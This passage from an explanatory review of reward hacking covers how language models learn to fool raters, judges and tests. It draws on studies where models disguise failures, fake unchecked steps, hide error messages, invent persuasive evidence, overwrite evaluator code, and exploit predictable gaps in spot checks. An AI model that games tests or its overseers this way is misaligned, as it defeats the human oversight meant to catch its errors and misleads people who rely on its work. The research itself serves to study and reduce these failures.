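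Cheating spread to some tasks that the models had not seen in training, including a chess game. Khalifa and colleagues also report that cheating learned on their number puzzle carried over robustly to other kinds of task. But the spread was uneven in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment. The models usually tried the first trick that occurred to them and then stopped. In a maze task, they seldom looked for the file that calculated their reward, though they exploited it on the few occasions when they found that they could.

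Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had acquired a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them. They did not see fairly even gains wherever a score could be gamed, which a general drive for reward should have produced. This behavior falls somewhere between local gaming and a general habit.

The researchers found almost no wider misconduct. Both models scored close to zero on the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, except for one test on which Kimi had also sometimes misbehaved before training. The researchers also tried to provoke a change by telling a model during training that reward hacking was evil and that it must never do it. Cheating fell briefly, then recovered, and the model's behaviour elsewhere stayed the same.

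These models were not immune to emergent misalignment, because both developed it after imitating bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that explicit information about cheats might lead a model to treat "reward hacking" as a single trait with a bad reputation. A model that discovers the cheats one at a time might learn them as separate skills. This cannot be the whole explanation, since MacDiarmid and colleagues also saw misconduct spread when they mentioned the cheats only in the instructions. However, such instructions might have a similar effect to the documents.

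Yudelson and Ivanov's training may also have been too short or too closely tied to programming. They say their null result is practically no evidence against reward hacking leading to serious misalignment in future models. Tests can also miss misalignment that appears only under particular conditions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common countermeasures can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers. For this reason, one reader suggested testing Yudelson and Ivanov's models with the prompts used in their training.

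Published results may also overstate how reliably reward hacking produces emergent misalignment. Another reader of their post wrote that several groups had tried to produce it this way, failed, and published nothing, but nobody has confirmed this.

### What spread does to the size argument

Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters can be fooled on one training task in 10,000, and that the model learns to gain one extra point by fooling them. People then use the model for a million tasks and cannot properly check 10% of the results. If the model games only the kind of task it learned to exploit, and that kind is as rare as in training, the gaming affects about 100 tasks. If the gaming also spreads to one in 20 of the tasks that people cannot properly check, it affects about 5,000 more. If it spreads to all of them, it affects 100,000. Δ is 0.0001 in each case, because it depends only on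 the training tasks.

In Marks and colleagues' experiment, the simulated reward model gave no reward for exploiting the five held-out errors, so those errors contributed nothing to Δ. The trained model still came to exploit them more than twice as often as before. A developer who calculated Δ perfectly could not have predicted this increase from Δ alone.

The rest of training may limit the spread. If raters catch every attempt to fool them on the other 9,999 tasks, a model that tries to fool them everywhere will lose reward, and training will discourage it. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, varied safety training based on human feedback was one of the measures that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues. But training does little to discourage a model from first checking whether it can fool the raters and working honestly when it can't. A model with this habit loses no reward in training,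 and it could still game tasks wherever people later fail to check.

Researchers have yet to show which of these outcomes follows from a rare mistake. Golechha and colleagues, Jose and Stastny, and Yudelson and Ivanov all used tasks designed to reward cheating, and Marks and colleagues rewarded little besides cheating. A model that finds one exploitable task among thousands of well-rated ones gets much less practice at gaming than the models in those studies, and much more at honest work. It might treat the exploit as an exception. The harm would then be roughly confined to similar tasks, and the optimists' small average would be a fair guide to how often it occurs. Cotra's proposed experiment with more and less accurate raters could test this if researchers also examined the model on tasks on which it had never been rated.

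## How the advantage grows as tasks outpace the raters

In the accept-or-reject example, raters judged 97.7% of honest work correctly, and the reward advantage, Δ, was only 0.02. Both figures are for tasks that the model mostly solves and the raters mostly understand. On harder tasks, raters make more mistakes and the model has more failures to disguise.

### Why agreement between raters is not accuracy

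Developers often have no reliable answers to check raters against, so they measure how often raters agree with one another. Disagreement on a factual question shows that somebody is wrong, but high agreement is harder to interpret because raters can share a mistake. Two teachers who believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia will both mark "Canberra" wrong.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked students with programming experience to judge whether programs were correct. The students' judgements had a correlation of 0.63 with one another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation, but only 0.49 with the truth. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have agreed only because each was partly tracking the truth, and the correlation between two students would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Much of their agreement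 must have had another source, likely that they checked programs in the same way, usually with two or three simple tests. Most of them could therefore have accepted a program that passed simple tests but failed on unusual inputs.

Experts also disagree with one another. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading AI judges with human graders in medicine and science. The judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that reaches 100 when two graders never differ. Human graders on two professional benchmarks, HealthBench and PRBench, had agreed with one another about as much.

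A majority vote among raters corrects for unrelated mistakes but not shared ones. If nine raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 98% of the time when they err independently, but only 80% of the time when they all err on the same answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Kohli in which nine leading AI judges were worth only about two independent votes.

Raters can also share a mistake because they share a belief about the model. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who believes the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car is less skilled, that rating teaches it to take a road it cannot drive safely. In an experiment, Dandekar and colleagues changed people's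 preferences by influencing their beliefs about the system's ability. A developer that gives all its raters the same briefing could therefore shift all their ratings in the same direction.

Individual raters also contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, though this figure counts every annotator equally, however few pairs they had. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100.

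Changes of mind like this make ratings less accurate but add little to Δ, because the model can't influence whether it gets the 100 or the 10. A model could gain more from raters whose scores depend on wording. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are, one annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request that was worded differently. If raters are as sensitive to the wording of a model's replies, the model could learn to use wording that they rate as less harmful. This is a guess, because Ghafouri and colleagues tested only the wording of requests.

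The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests 13.2 points less harmful on average than the other half did. Because this difference ran in one direction, averaging the ratings would not remove it. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The data do not establish which half was closer to the truth.

### Mistakes in tests that experts wrote

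Developers can use tests instead of raters, but correct tests are hard to write for difficult tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that come from real software projects and were screened by professional developers. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That rate does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI looked where flaws were most likely. But even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the set would have this flaw. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them.

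Such errors matter more as a model improves. Suppose the tests for 5% of problems reject correct work, and the model solves 98% of the rest. It fails 1.9% of all problems through its own mistakes and another 5% because of the tests, so flawed tests cause nearly three-quarters of its failures. Most of the reward it could still gain would come from learning what the flawed tests accept.

A test that rejects correct work adds to Δ only if some wrong answer passes, which happens in many cases. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which an automated attacker tried to get program changes known to be wrong past the tests in SWE-bench Verified. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks at the first attempt and on 28.5% after repeated attempts. When a language model wrote replacement tests, 61.9% were defective and rejected the correct solution.

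These are evaluation sets, and developers may use different tests in training. But developers need far more problems for training than for evaluation, so they probably check each training problem less carefully.

### What difficulty does to the formula

When raters either accept or reject the work, the advantage is

Δ = (1 − s)(f1 − f0)

where s is the share of tasks solved, and f0 and f1 are the rates at which raters accept plain and dressed-up failures. Harder tasks can change all three. Suppose the model now solves only 40% of its tasks, and raters accept 30% of plain failures and 60% of dressed-up ones. They might accept a plain failure because they overlook an admission in a long answer, or because they think nobody could do better. Then

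Δ = 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.18

The advantage of 0.18 is nine times that in the easy case, because the model fails six times as often and disguising a failure raises its chance of acceptance 1.5 times as much (30 points instead of 20). With the KL penalty in the earlier table, this is enough to make almost every attempt rater-satisfying.

If only the failure rate changes, Δ grows gradually. With the gap between f1 and f0 fixed at 20 points, each ten-point fall in the share of solved tasks adds 0.02 to Δ, which reaches 0.12 when the model solves 40%. Δ grows faster if raters also get worse at spotting disguised failures, because the two changes multiply.

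The advantage can grow abruptly if raters rely on a single check that stops working. A rater who can run a program in a minute will catch most false claims about what it does. If the next program takes a week to run, the rater has only the model's report to judge by, and f1 might jump from 25% to 80%. If the model solves 40% of its tasks and raters accept 5% of plain failures, this jump raises Δ from 0.12 to 0.45.

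The advantage can also shrink on hard tasks. The last two rows of the table show how, again with invented numbers.

| Situation | Tasks solved (s) | Plain failures accepted (f0) | Dressed-up failures accepted (f1) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 90% | 5% | 25% | 0.02 |
| Hard tasks | 40% | 30% | 60% | 0.18 |
| Hard tasks, raters who accept almost anything | 40% | 85% | 90% | 0.03 |
| Hard tasks, a much more capable model | 95% | 30% | 60% | 0.015 |

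When raters accept almost anything, a model gains little from either disguising its failures or doing the task. If raters accept 85% of plain failures, correct work can raise the chance of acceptance by at most 15 percentage points. Raters are probably seldom this lenient towards a model that reports its failures clearly, since it takes no expertise to reject an answer that begins "I could not prove this". An honest model may therefore keep f0 low by being open about its failures, even on tasks so hard that raters accept most disguised failures.

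A more capable model has fewer failures to disguise, so Δ falls to 0.015 in the last row. But a model that knows more than its raters will sometimes have a true answer that they reject. Suppose that on 5% of tasks, raters accept the true answer 30% of the time and the false answer they expect 80% of the time. By the earlier formula for wrongly rejected answers, this adds 0.05 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.025 to Δ, more than the model gains from disguising its failures.

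### Long tasks that raters cannot watch

A task can outpace its raters just by being long. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an installation assistant learned to hide error messages. They kept the example small to isolate the effect, but in practice they expect it to appear in larger systems, with logs thousands of lines long. They also point to ChatGPT's web browsing, where users rate answers without seeing the web pages the model read. OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to train models on those ratings.

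In Lang and colleagues' analysis, a rater sees some trace of the work, such as a log, and scores the average value of what might have produced it. Any two pieces of work that leave the same trace get the same score, even if one is a success and the other a hidden failure. Training would favour whatever looks best to the rater, even with unlimited comparisons. This can happen without carelessness or ignorance, because Lang and colleagues assume that the raters could judge the work properly if they saw all of it. They expect real raters to do no better than these idealised ones.

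Suppose a rater has time to check ten steps of a model's work, chosen at random, and the model has faked one step. If the work has 20 steps, the rater misses the fake half the time. An equally careful rater misses it 90% of the time with 100 steps and 99% of the time with 1,000. If the rater would accept an openly reported failure 5% of the time, faking the step instead raises the chance of acceptance by 45 percentage points with 20 steps, 85 with 100 and 94 with 1,000. Most of the increase comes early, while spot checks still catch a fair share of fakes.

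### Raters who became easier to fool

The main evidence from human raters comes from Wen and colleagues, who trained two small language models and asked people to judge the models' output from before and after training. In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could write tests and run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

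Automatic stand-ins for human raters supplied the reward during training. For question answering, the researchers tried a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they imitated how the students checked programs by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

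| Task and source of reward | Rise in raters' approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

*Source: Wen and colleagues.*

Raters approved of the trained models' work more often, but it was hardly more likely to be correct. The approval rates for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain their rise. The raters also made at least as much effort, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

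Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for truly correct answers. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. Flaws in the stand-in rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore probably caused the other models to mislead raters.

The trained models had learned to make their failures more convincing. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it argued more consistently, and raters found its invented evidence more persuasive. The programming model's wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program fooled its rater despite passing only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's program for the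 same problem passed 58.3% but did not fool its rater.

The models had never seen the students' tests. They had learned to satisfy an imitation of a human rater, and the skill carried over to real people. Training therefore partly determines f1, the acceptance rate for disguised failures, and Δ can grow while the tasks and the raters stay the same. If a model failed half its programming tasks and its raters' approval were the reward, an 18-point rise in the acceptance of wrong programs would add about 0.09 points of reward per task, more than four times the total advantage in the easy example.

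The figures before training do not measure f0, because the untrained models also presented their wrong answers as right. Raters would presumably have accepted fewer answers that admitted failure, which would make the true gap wider. But the models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the time limits were short. Raters with a whole day per program would have caught more errors. Wen and colleagues did not test raters of different ability.

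### Wrong answers from stronger models

Training hardly changed the number of correct answers in those experiments. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the model doing the work is more capable. They had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without an answer key.

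The judges usually recognised correct solutions, but they were much worse at rejecting wrong ones when stronger models wrote them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make obvious slips, whereas a strong model that overlooks a case early on reasons consistently from there, so its solution reads well.

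A stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, which reduces Δ. Suppose that the weaker model solves 40% of its problems and the stronger one 80%, and that the judge accepts 5% of admitted failures. With the acceptance rates that follow from Zhou and colleagues' figures,

weaker model: Δ = 0.6 × (0.32 − 0.05) ≈ 0.16

stronger model: Δ = 0.2 × (0.83 − 0.05) ≈ 0.16

The stronger model fails a third as often, but it can gain about three times as much from each failure. This assumes, as before, that it notices its failures.

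Judges rejected more correct solutions on harder problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how well they rejected wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the rate at which judges rejected correct solutions rose from 0.6% on the easiest quarter of problems to 49.0% on the hardest. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often worked out their own answer and compared the solution with it. On hard problems, 39.1% of mistaken rejections contained an error in the judge's own answer. A model that could predict that wrong answer might then get a higher reward for giving it than for giving the right one, as in Cotra's example of the medieval Church.

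For AI judges, then, a jump in f1 like the one in the 0.18 example is more likely to come from a stronger model than from harder problems alone. Difficulty may matter more for people, who run out of time. The experiment compared different models, none of which was learning from the judges' verdicts. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has directly measured whether a judge's accuracy falls in this way as a single model trains.

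### Judges who credited more mistakes as training went on

Mahmoud and colleagues came closer to such a measurement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. A judge checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge considered met. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit but that a panel of three leading models unanimously judged unmet.

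With the weaker judge, the wrongly credited share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The weaker judge had seemed passable on the untrained model's answers, agreeing with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria.

The share of wrong credits could also rise because real improvements run out. If 39 of 100 new credits are mistakes at first, and the number of real improvements later falls from 61 to 21, then 39 of 60 new credits are mistakes, or 65%, even though the judge makes no more mistakes than before. Two results on HealthBench suggest that this was not the only cause. The model trained with the weaker medical judge improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger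 judge kept improving.

The other result comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), an experiment with medical models that counted all the physicians' criteria, not just newly credited ones. Before the models were trained, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed about a quarter of the criteria that another judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked as unmet. After training, the share was nearly half. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria.

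Most of the mistakes Mahmoud and colleagues found were ordinary oversights, in which the judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied something it had to state, or covered the right topic without making the required point. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the three kinds appeared in nearly the same proportions with both judges and throughout training. The model produced more answers of the kinds the judges already tended to overrate, and had apparently not discovered a new trick like "Thought process:".

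Larger models did not make the problem worse. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the wrongly credited share again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. This fits less well with Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger models' errors are harder to detect, though all three models came from the same family and answered the same questions.

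### How oversight weakens as the gap in ability widens

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable system, and gives both players Elo ratings, as in chess. Two players with equal ratings each win half their games. A player rated 100 points lower wins about 36% of games, falling to 24% at 200 points lower and 9% at 400. The overseer's win rate therefore drops fastest while the gap is still small.

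In this model, a player's skill at the oversight game depends on its general ability only within a certain range. Below that range, the player cannot do the task at all, and small improvements do not help. Within it, skill rises linearly with general ability until the player has mastered the task, after which greater ability adds nothing. The gap between overseer and system may therefore stay small for some time, widen steadily as the system improves, and stop widening once the system has mastered the game.

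Engels and colleagues also considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next. When the final system was 400 Elo points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimated chance that oversight succeeded was 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in the game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about backdoors in code and 9.4% in one named Wargames. The chances were lower for stronger systems. Success varied widely between games at the same gap in ability, so how people check a model's work may matter as much as how far the model has outpaced them. These rates come from games with a winner and a loser, so they are only a loose guide to how often raters accept disguised failures.

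On very long tasks, a model's apparent ability can depend heavily on whether the grader accepts cheating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, it estimated 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counts as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither estimate robust. The gap between them comes from how METR scored cheating in its own tests, so it doesn't measure how much reward similar cheating earned while OpenAI trained the model.

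## What lowers the advantage, and by how much

In the earlier example of hard tasks, the model fails 60% of the time and Δ is 0.18. Developers can lower Δ by making exploitable rater mistakes rarer or by reducing what the model gains from each one. Halving either has the same effect on Δ, but the effects on behaviour can differ, because a model that recognises when it can exploit a mistake responds to the gain from that mistake, however rare such mistakes are.

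### Better-informed raters

Suppose developers replace ordinary raters, who accept 60% of disguised failures and 30% of plain ones, with specialists who accept 10% and 5%. Δ falls from 0.18 to 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. With the KL penalty (β = 0.01) and starting share (1 in 1,000) used earlier, the rater-satisfying share falls from almost 100% to 2%. Even a model that recognised all its failures would disguise only 13% of them.

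Cotra considers a more ambitious version in her *Appendices*. The model answers questions from people who believe the Earth is flat, while people who know it is round rate its honesty. Developers could repeat this at many levels, with 12-year-olds rating what the model tells 9-year-olds, 15-year-olds rating what it tells 12-year-olds, and so on, in the hope that the model learns that someone better informed is always watching.

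Cotra grants that this would probably stop some kinds of deception. But Alex, her imagined model, would understand that the sequence has to end somewhere. It could always act as if its raters were the most informed and thoughtful people its designers could plausibly employ, and exploit whatever mistakes those people make. Even if the medieval Church had used only its brightest scholars as raters, complete honesty would not have earned the most reward.

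Cotra's reply shows that better raters leave some advantage in place, but not that the advantage is large enough to change the model's behaviour. In the example with specialists, it is mostly too small to do so, but that depends on how the specialists improve the ratings. Suppose they remove the gain from disguising failures in every field but one, which accounts for a twentieth of the failures and where they share the ordinary raters' false beliefs. Δ falls even further, to 0.009, but the gain in that field is still 0.3, so a model that recognises the field will go on disguising nearly all its failures there. Her reply is therefore strongest for mistakes that even the best available raters share.

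Raters who make different mistakes offer some protection against gaming. If half of them overrate a politically slanted answer by 0.3 points and the other half underrate it by 0.3, a model that cannot tell them apart gains nothing from the slant. Cotra accepts that some errors would cancel out this way, but she expects tactics such as flattery to work on almost everyone.

Most of the evidence that a better judge reduces gaming comes from AI judges, such as those in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, rather than human raters.

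### Occasional checks with a penalty

Developers may be able to check some outputs accurately even if they cannot afford to check them all. Let a be the share they check. Let g be the average gain from gaming an unchecked task instead of working honestly, and c the loss, compared with honest work, when a check catches the model. The average gain from gaming is then

(1 − a) × g − a × c

This is zero or less, so that gaming no longer pays, when

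a ≥ g / (g + c)

In the easy accept-or-reject example, disguising a failure gains 0.2 on average. If the penalty for getting caught is one point, developers need to check 0.2/1.2, or about 17%, of the failures to remove this gain. Checking only 10% lowers the average gain per failure to 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.08, and Δ falls from 0.02 to 0.008. With a nine-point penalty, they would need to check only about 2% to remove the gain.

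If a model caught gaming scores no worse than one that admits a failure, the penalty c is zero, and gaming has the higher expected score unless developers check everything.

The formula also assumes that the check is reliable. If it catches only half of the disguised failures, developers have to check 33% of failures instead of 17%. If it also wrongly penalises one honest report in ten, they have to check 40%. If it catches fewer than one disguised failure in six, no amount of checking is enough at this penalty.

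Checks must also be hard to predict. If the model can tell that nobody checks its longest reports, a is zero for those reports, whatever its average across all reports. Cotra discusses staging opportunities to cheat, such as an apparent chance to change the raters' scores, and heavily penalizing the model for taking them. In her *Appendices*, she expects this to deter some fraud and hacking even where the model could have got away with it, because the model could not always tell a trap from a real opportunity.

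Egashira and colleagues tested occasional checks without an extra penalty by using a flawed verifier for the rewards on most training steps and a perfect one on the rest. With flaws that normally caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier once every ten steps was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. With a flaw that normally caused collapse, checking that often only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took the perfect verifier on every second step.

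Even then, the models usually kept producing the feature that the flawed verifier wrongly rewarded, and learned to combine it with correct working. The checking formula helps explain this. A perfect verifier gives a correct solution the same reward with or without an added word, so c is zero and checks cannot remove the advantage of adding it. Replacing the working with made-up program output, however, usually produces a wrong answer, which gets no reward on the checked steps.

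Which answers are checked can matter as much as how many. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that rewarded models for agreeing with the majority of their own answers, which can reinforce shared errors until training collapses. Supplying true answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

Developers can also use an imperfect detector to reduce the reward for suspected cheating. In Wu and Tang's experiment, Phi-4-mini learned to overwrite the program that evaluated it, and the researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that accompanied such shortcuts. According to Gupta and Joshi, giving answers less credit when this pattern was strong cut the cheating rate from 99.9% to 24.9%. The share of programming problems solved at the first attempt rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

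These experiments all used automatic rewards. Egashira and colleagues' perfect verifier could calculate the answer to every sum, but developers often rely on human raters because they have no comparable check.

### Critics that help the judge

On a hard task, even a rater with plenty of time may need help. A critic, usually another AI model, can point out faults in the work. If this exposes disguised failures, raters accept fewer of them, and the model being rated gains less by disguising them. In debate training, the critic learns alongside the model it criticises.

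Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning with ratings from an AI model instead of people. The researchers trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to act as both a solver, which answered competition-style mathematics problems, and a critic, which argued that the solver's answers were wrong.

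A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the critique and judged eight times whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The solver began slightly below that level and soon passed it, while the judge's ability did not change. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run in which rewards were based on the answer key.

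Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained comments that imitated the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In a post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that in every setup they tried, a single model trained directly on the judge's rewards learned to hack the judge.

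With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The table shows the highest accuracy on problems outside the training set.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

*Source: Kenton and colleagues.*

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. It raised peak accuracy by only two percentage points, but avoiding the later decline may matter more. Without an answer key, developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they could easily train past that point.

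The critic helped most when it learned alongside the solver. In preliminary runs with a fixed critic, debate did no better than the judge alone. Showing the judge two solutions at once, a format similar to the comparisons in RLHF, made hacking start sooner.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. A single critique protected this weaker judge less well. When the solver could reply to the critique, accuracy came close to its level with the normal judge and a single critique.

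### False alarms

The critic also learned to game the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, though a short limit can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error.

Even with the limit, the critic sometimes objected to trivial ambiguities in a problem's wording. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or accused the solver of misreading the question, and easily swayed the judge.

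A critic's false alarms make raters reject good work, but this does not necessarily increase Δ, because rejections of correct work cancel out, as before. Suppose a model solves 40% of its tasks and raters accept 98% of its correct work, 60% of disguised failures and 5% of plain ones. If a critic changes these rates to 80%, 20% and 5%, Δ falls from 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 to 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

False alarms still do some harm, because the model learns from the difference in reward between good and bad work. In this example, the critic widens the gap in acceptance rates between correct work and disguised failures from 38 to 60 percentage points, despite the false alarms. If false alarms reduced the acceptance of correct work to 50%, the gap would be only 30 points, smaller than without a critic. Δ would still be 0.09, but the model would probably learn the task more slowly.

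False alarms increase Δ when they affect true answers more than false ones. For example, a correct but unfamiliar proof may be easier to criticize than a familiar mistake. A model that could predict this could get a higher reward by submitting the mistake.

A critic may also be able to identify the correct answer but unable to persuade the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic to classify solutions, and it learned to do so accurately. The critic improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict.

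Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues that had less encouraging results. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections. The problems in that experiment were easier, and the model could already solve most of them before training.

Mathematics is also a favourable test. In her *Appendices*, Cotra expects justifications to work well there because people can easily check a proof. In fields such as economics or policy, they have to weigh less conclusive evidence, and the most persuasive argument may be wrong. She adds that developers might abandon debate if explaining an answer to people takes much more effort than finding it. Debate training was also slower in the DeepMind experiment, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver.

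Evidence on whether debate helps human judges is mixed. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in early experiments where people debated questions about long texts. Later work found that debate helped when skilled people argued the two sides, but not when GPT-4 did. These experiments did not train a model on the judges' verdicts, so they cannot show whether people would judge accurately against a model that was learning to fool them.

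### Simulated raters with known flaws

A critic can point out an error that a rater missed, but the rater still has to judge whether the criticism is right. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* separates these two problems with a simplified version of Codenames, a party game about word associations. A small language model gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it picks a bad word. The true score is the number of good words the program guesses, up to six.

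The researchers trained the model on scores from simulated raters with different flaws. A negligent rater ignored two of the four bad words, so it sometimes overrated a clue. A biased rater considered all four but halved the similarity between two of them and the clue. When a critic was added, the model listed its target words, and the critic named bad words that the program would guess before one of them. The rater then only had to decide whether any of these criticisms was valid.

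In some runs, the researchers also rewarded the model for getting a higher score than a flawless rater would have given. The table shows the average true scores after training.

| Rater | True score | True score when paid to fool the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless, no critic | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Negligent, no critic | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Biased, no critic | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Negligent, with critic | 2.95 | 2.87 |
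| Biased, with critic | 2.60 | 2.40 |

*Source: Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking.*

Without a critic, the negligent rater thought the clues deserved an average of 4.22 points when they deserved 2.78. The critic eliminated the effect of negligence because the rater no longer had to search for bad words. The researchers acknowledge that this result follows from how they programmed the game. The game shows how a critic can help if it finds the relevant errors, but a real critic may miss them.

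The critic pointed out bad words but did not correct the rater's bias, so the rater still misjudged how similar those words were to the clue. The critic made the biased rater harder to exploit when the model was trying to fool it, but ordinary training gave a slightly lower score with the critic than without it. The researchers suggest that several raters might compensate for one another if their biases differ, but they see no easy remedy for biases that people share. Cotra's medieval scholars have the same problem, since a critic could explain exactly why the Earth goes round the Sun without changing their verdict.

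The critic also reduced the rater's work. A flawless rater made about nine comparisons per clue without a critic and just over two with one. But each training step took about twice as much computing as a step in which the model only listed its target words.

The game leaves out the main danger of using critics, which is that they may raise misleading objections that are too persuasive. As a reader of the post pointed out, the critic in the game could not do this, because its best criticism was always the bad word that determined the true score. The DeepMind experiment had no such constraint on the critic.

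### Repairing known mistakes

Developers can also correct individual mistakes they discover. The effect on Δ depends on whether the model has another trick that works equally well. If each of ten phrases makes a judge accept any answer, teaching the judge to ignore nine of them leaves Δ unchanged, because the model needs only one. But if each trick works on only one task, correcting half of the mistakes removes roughly half of the gain.

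The weak program tests in Zhang's experiment mostly allowed tricks of this narrow kind. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test sets removed about half of the false positives, and that examining 16 sample programs per task was enough to predict where the problems would be. In a separate evaluation of AI agents that use software tools, better-protected scoring programs cut the cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. The agents were not trained during that evaluation, so they had no chance to learn new ways around the protections.

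Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, taught an AI judge to reject inputs that had fooled it, then used its verdicts to train a small model on mathematics problems. Over ten runs of 8,000 answers each, the average number of wrong answers that earned a reward fell from 655 with the original judge to 42 with the retrained one. A few very bad runs inflated the first average, but the median also fell, from 168 to 40. Training collapsed into false positives in five of the ten runs with the original judge and in none with the retrained one.

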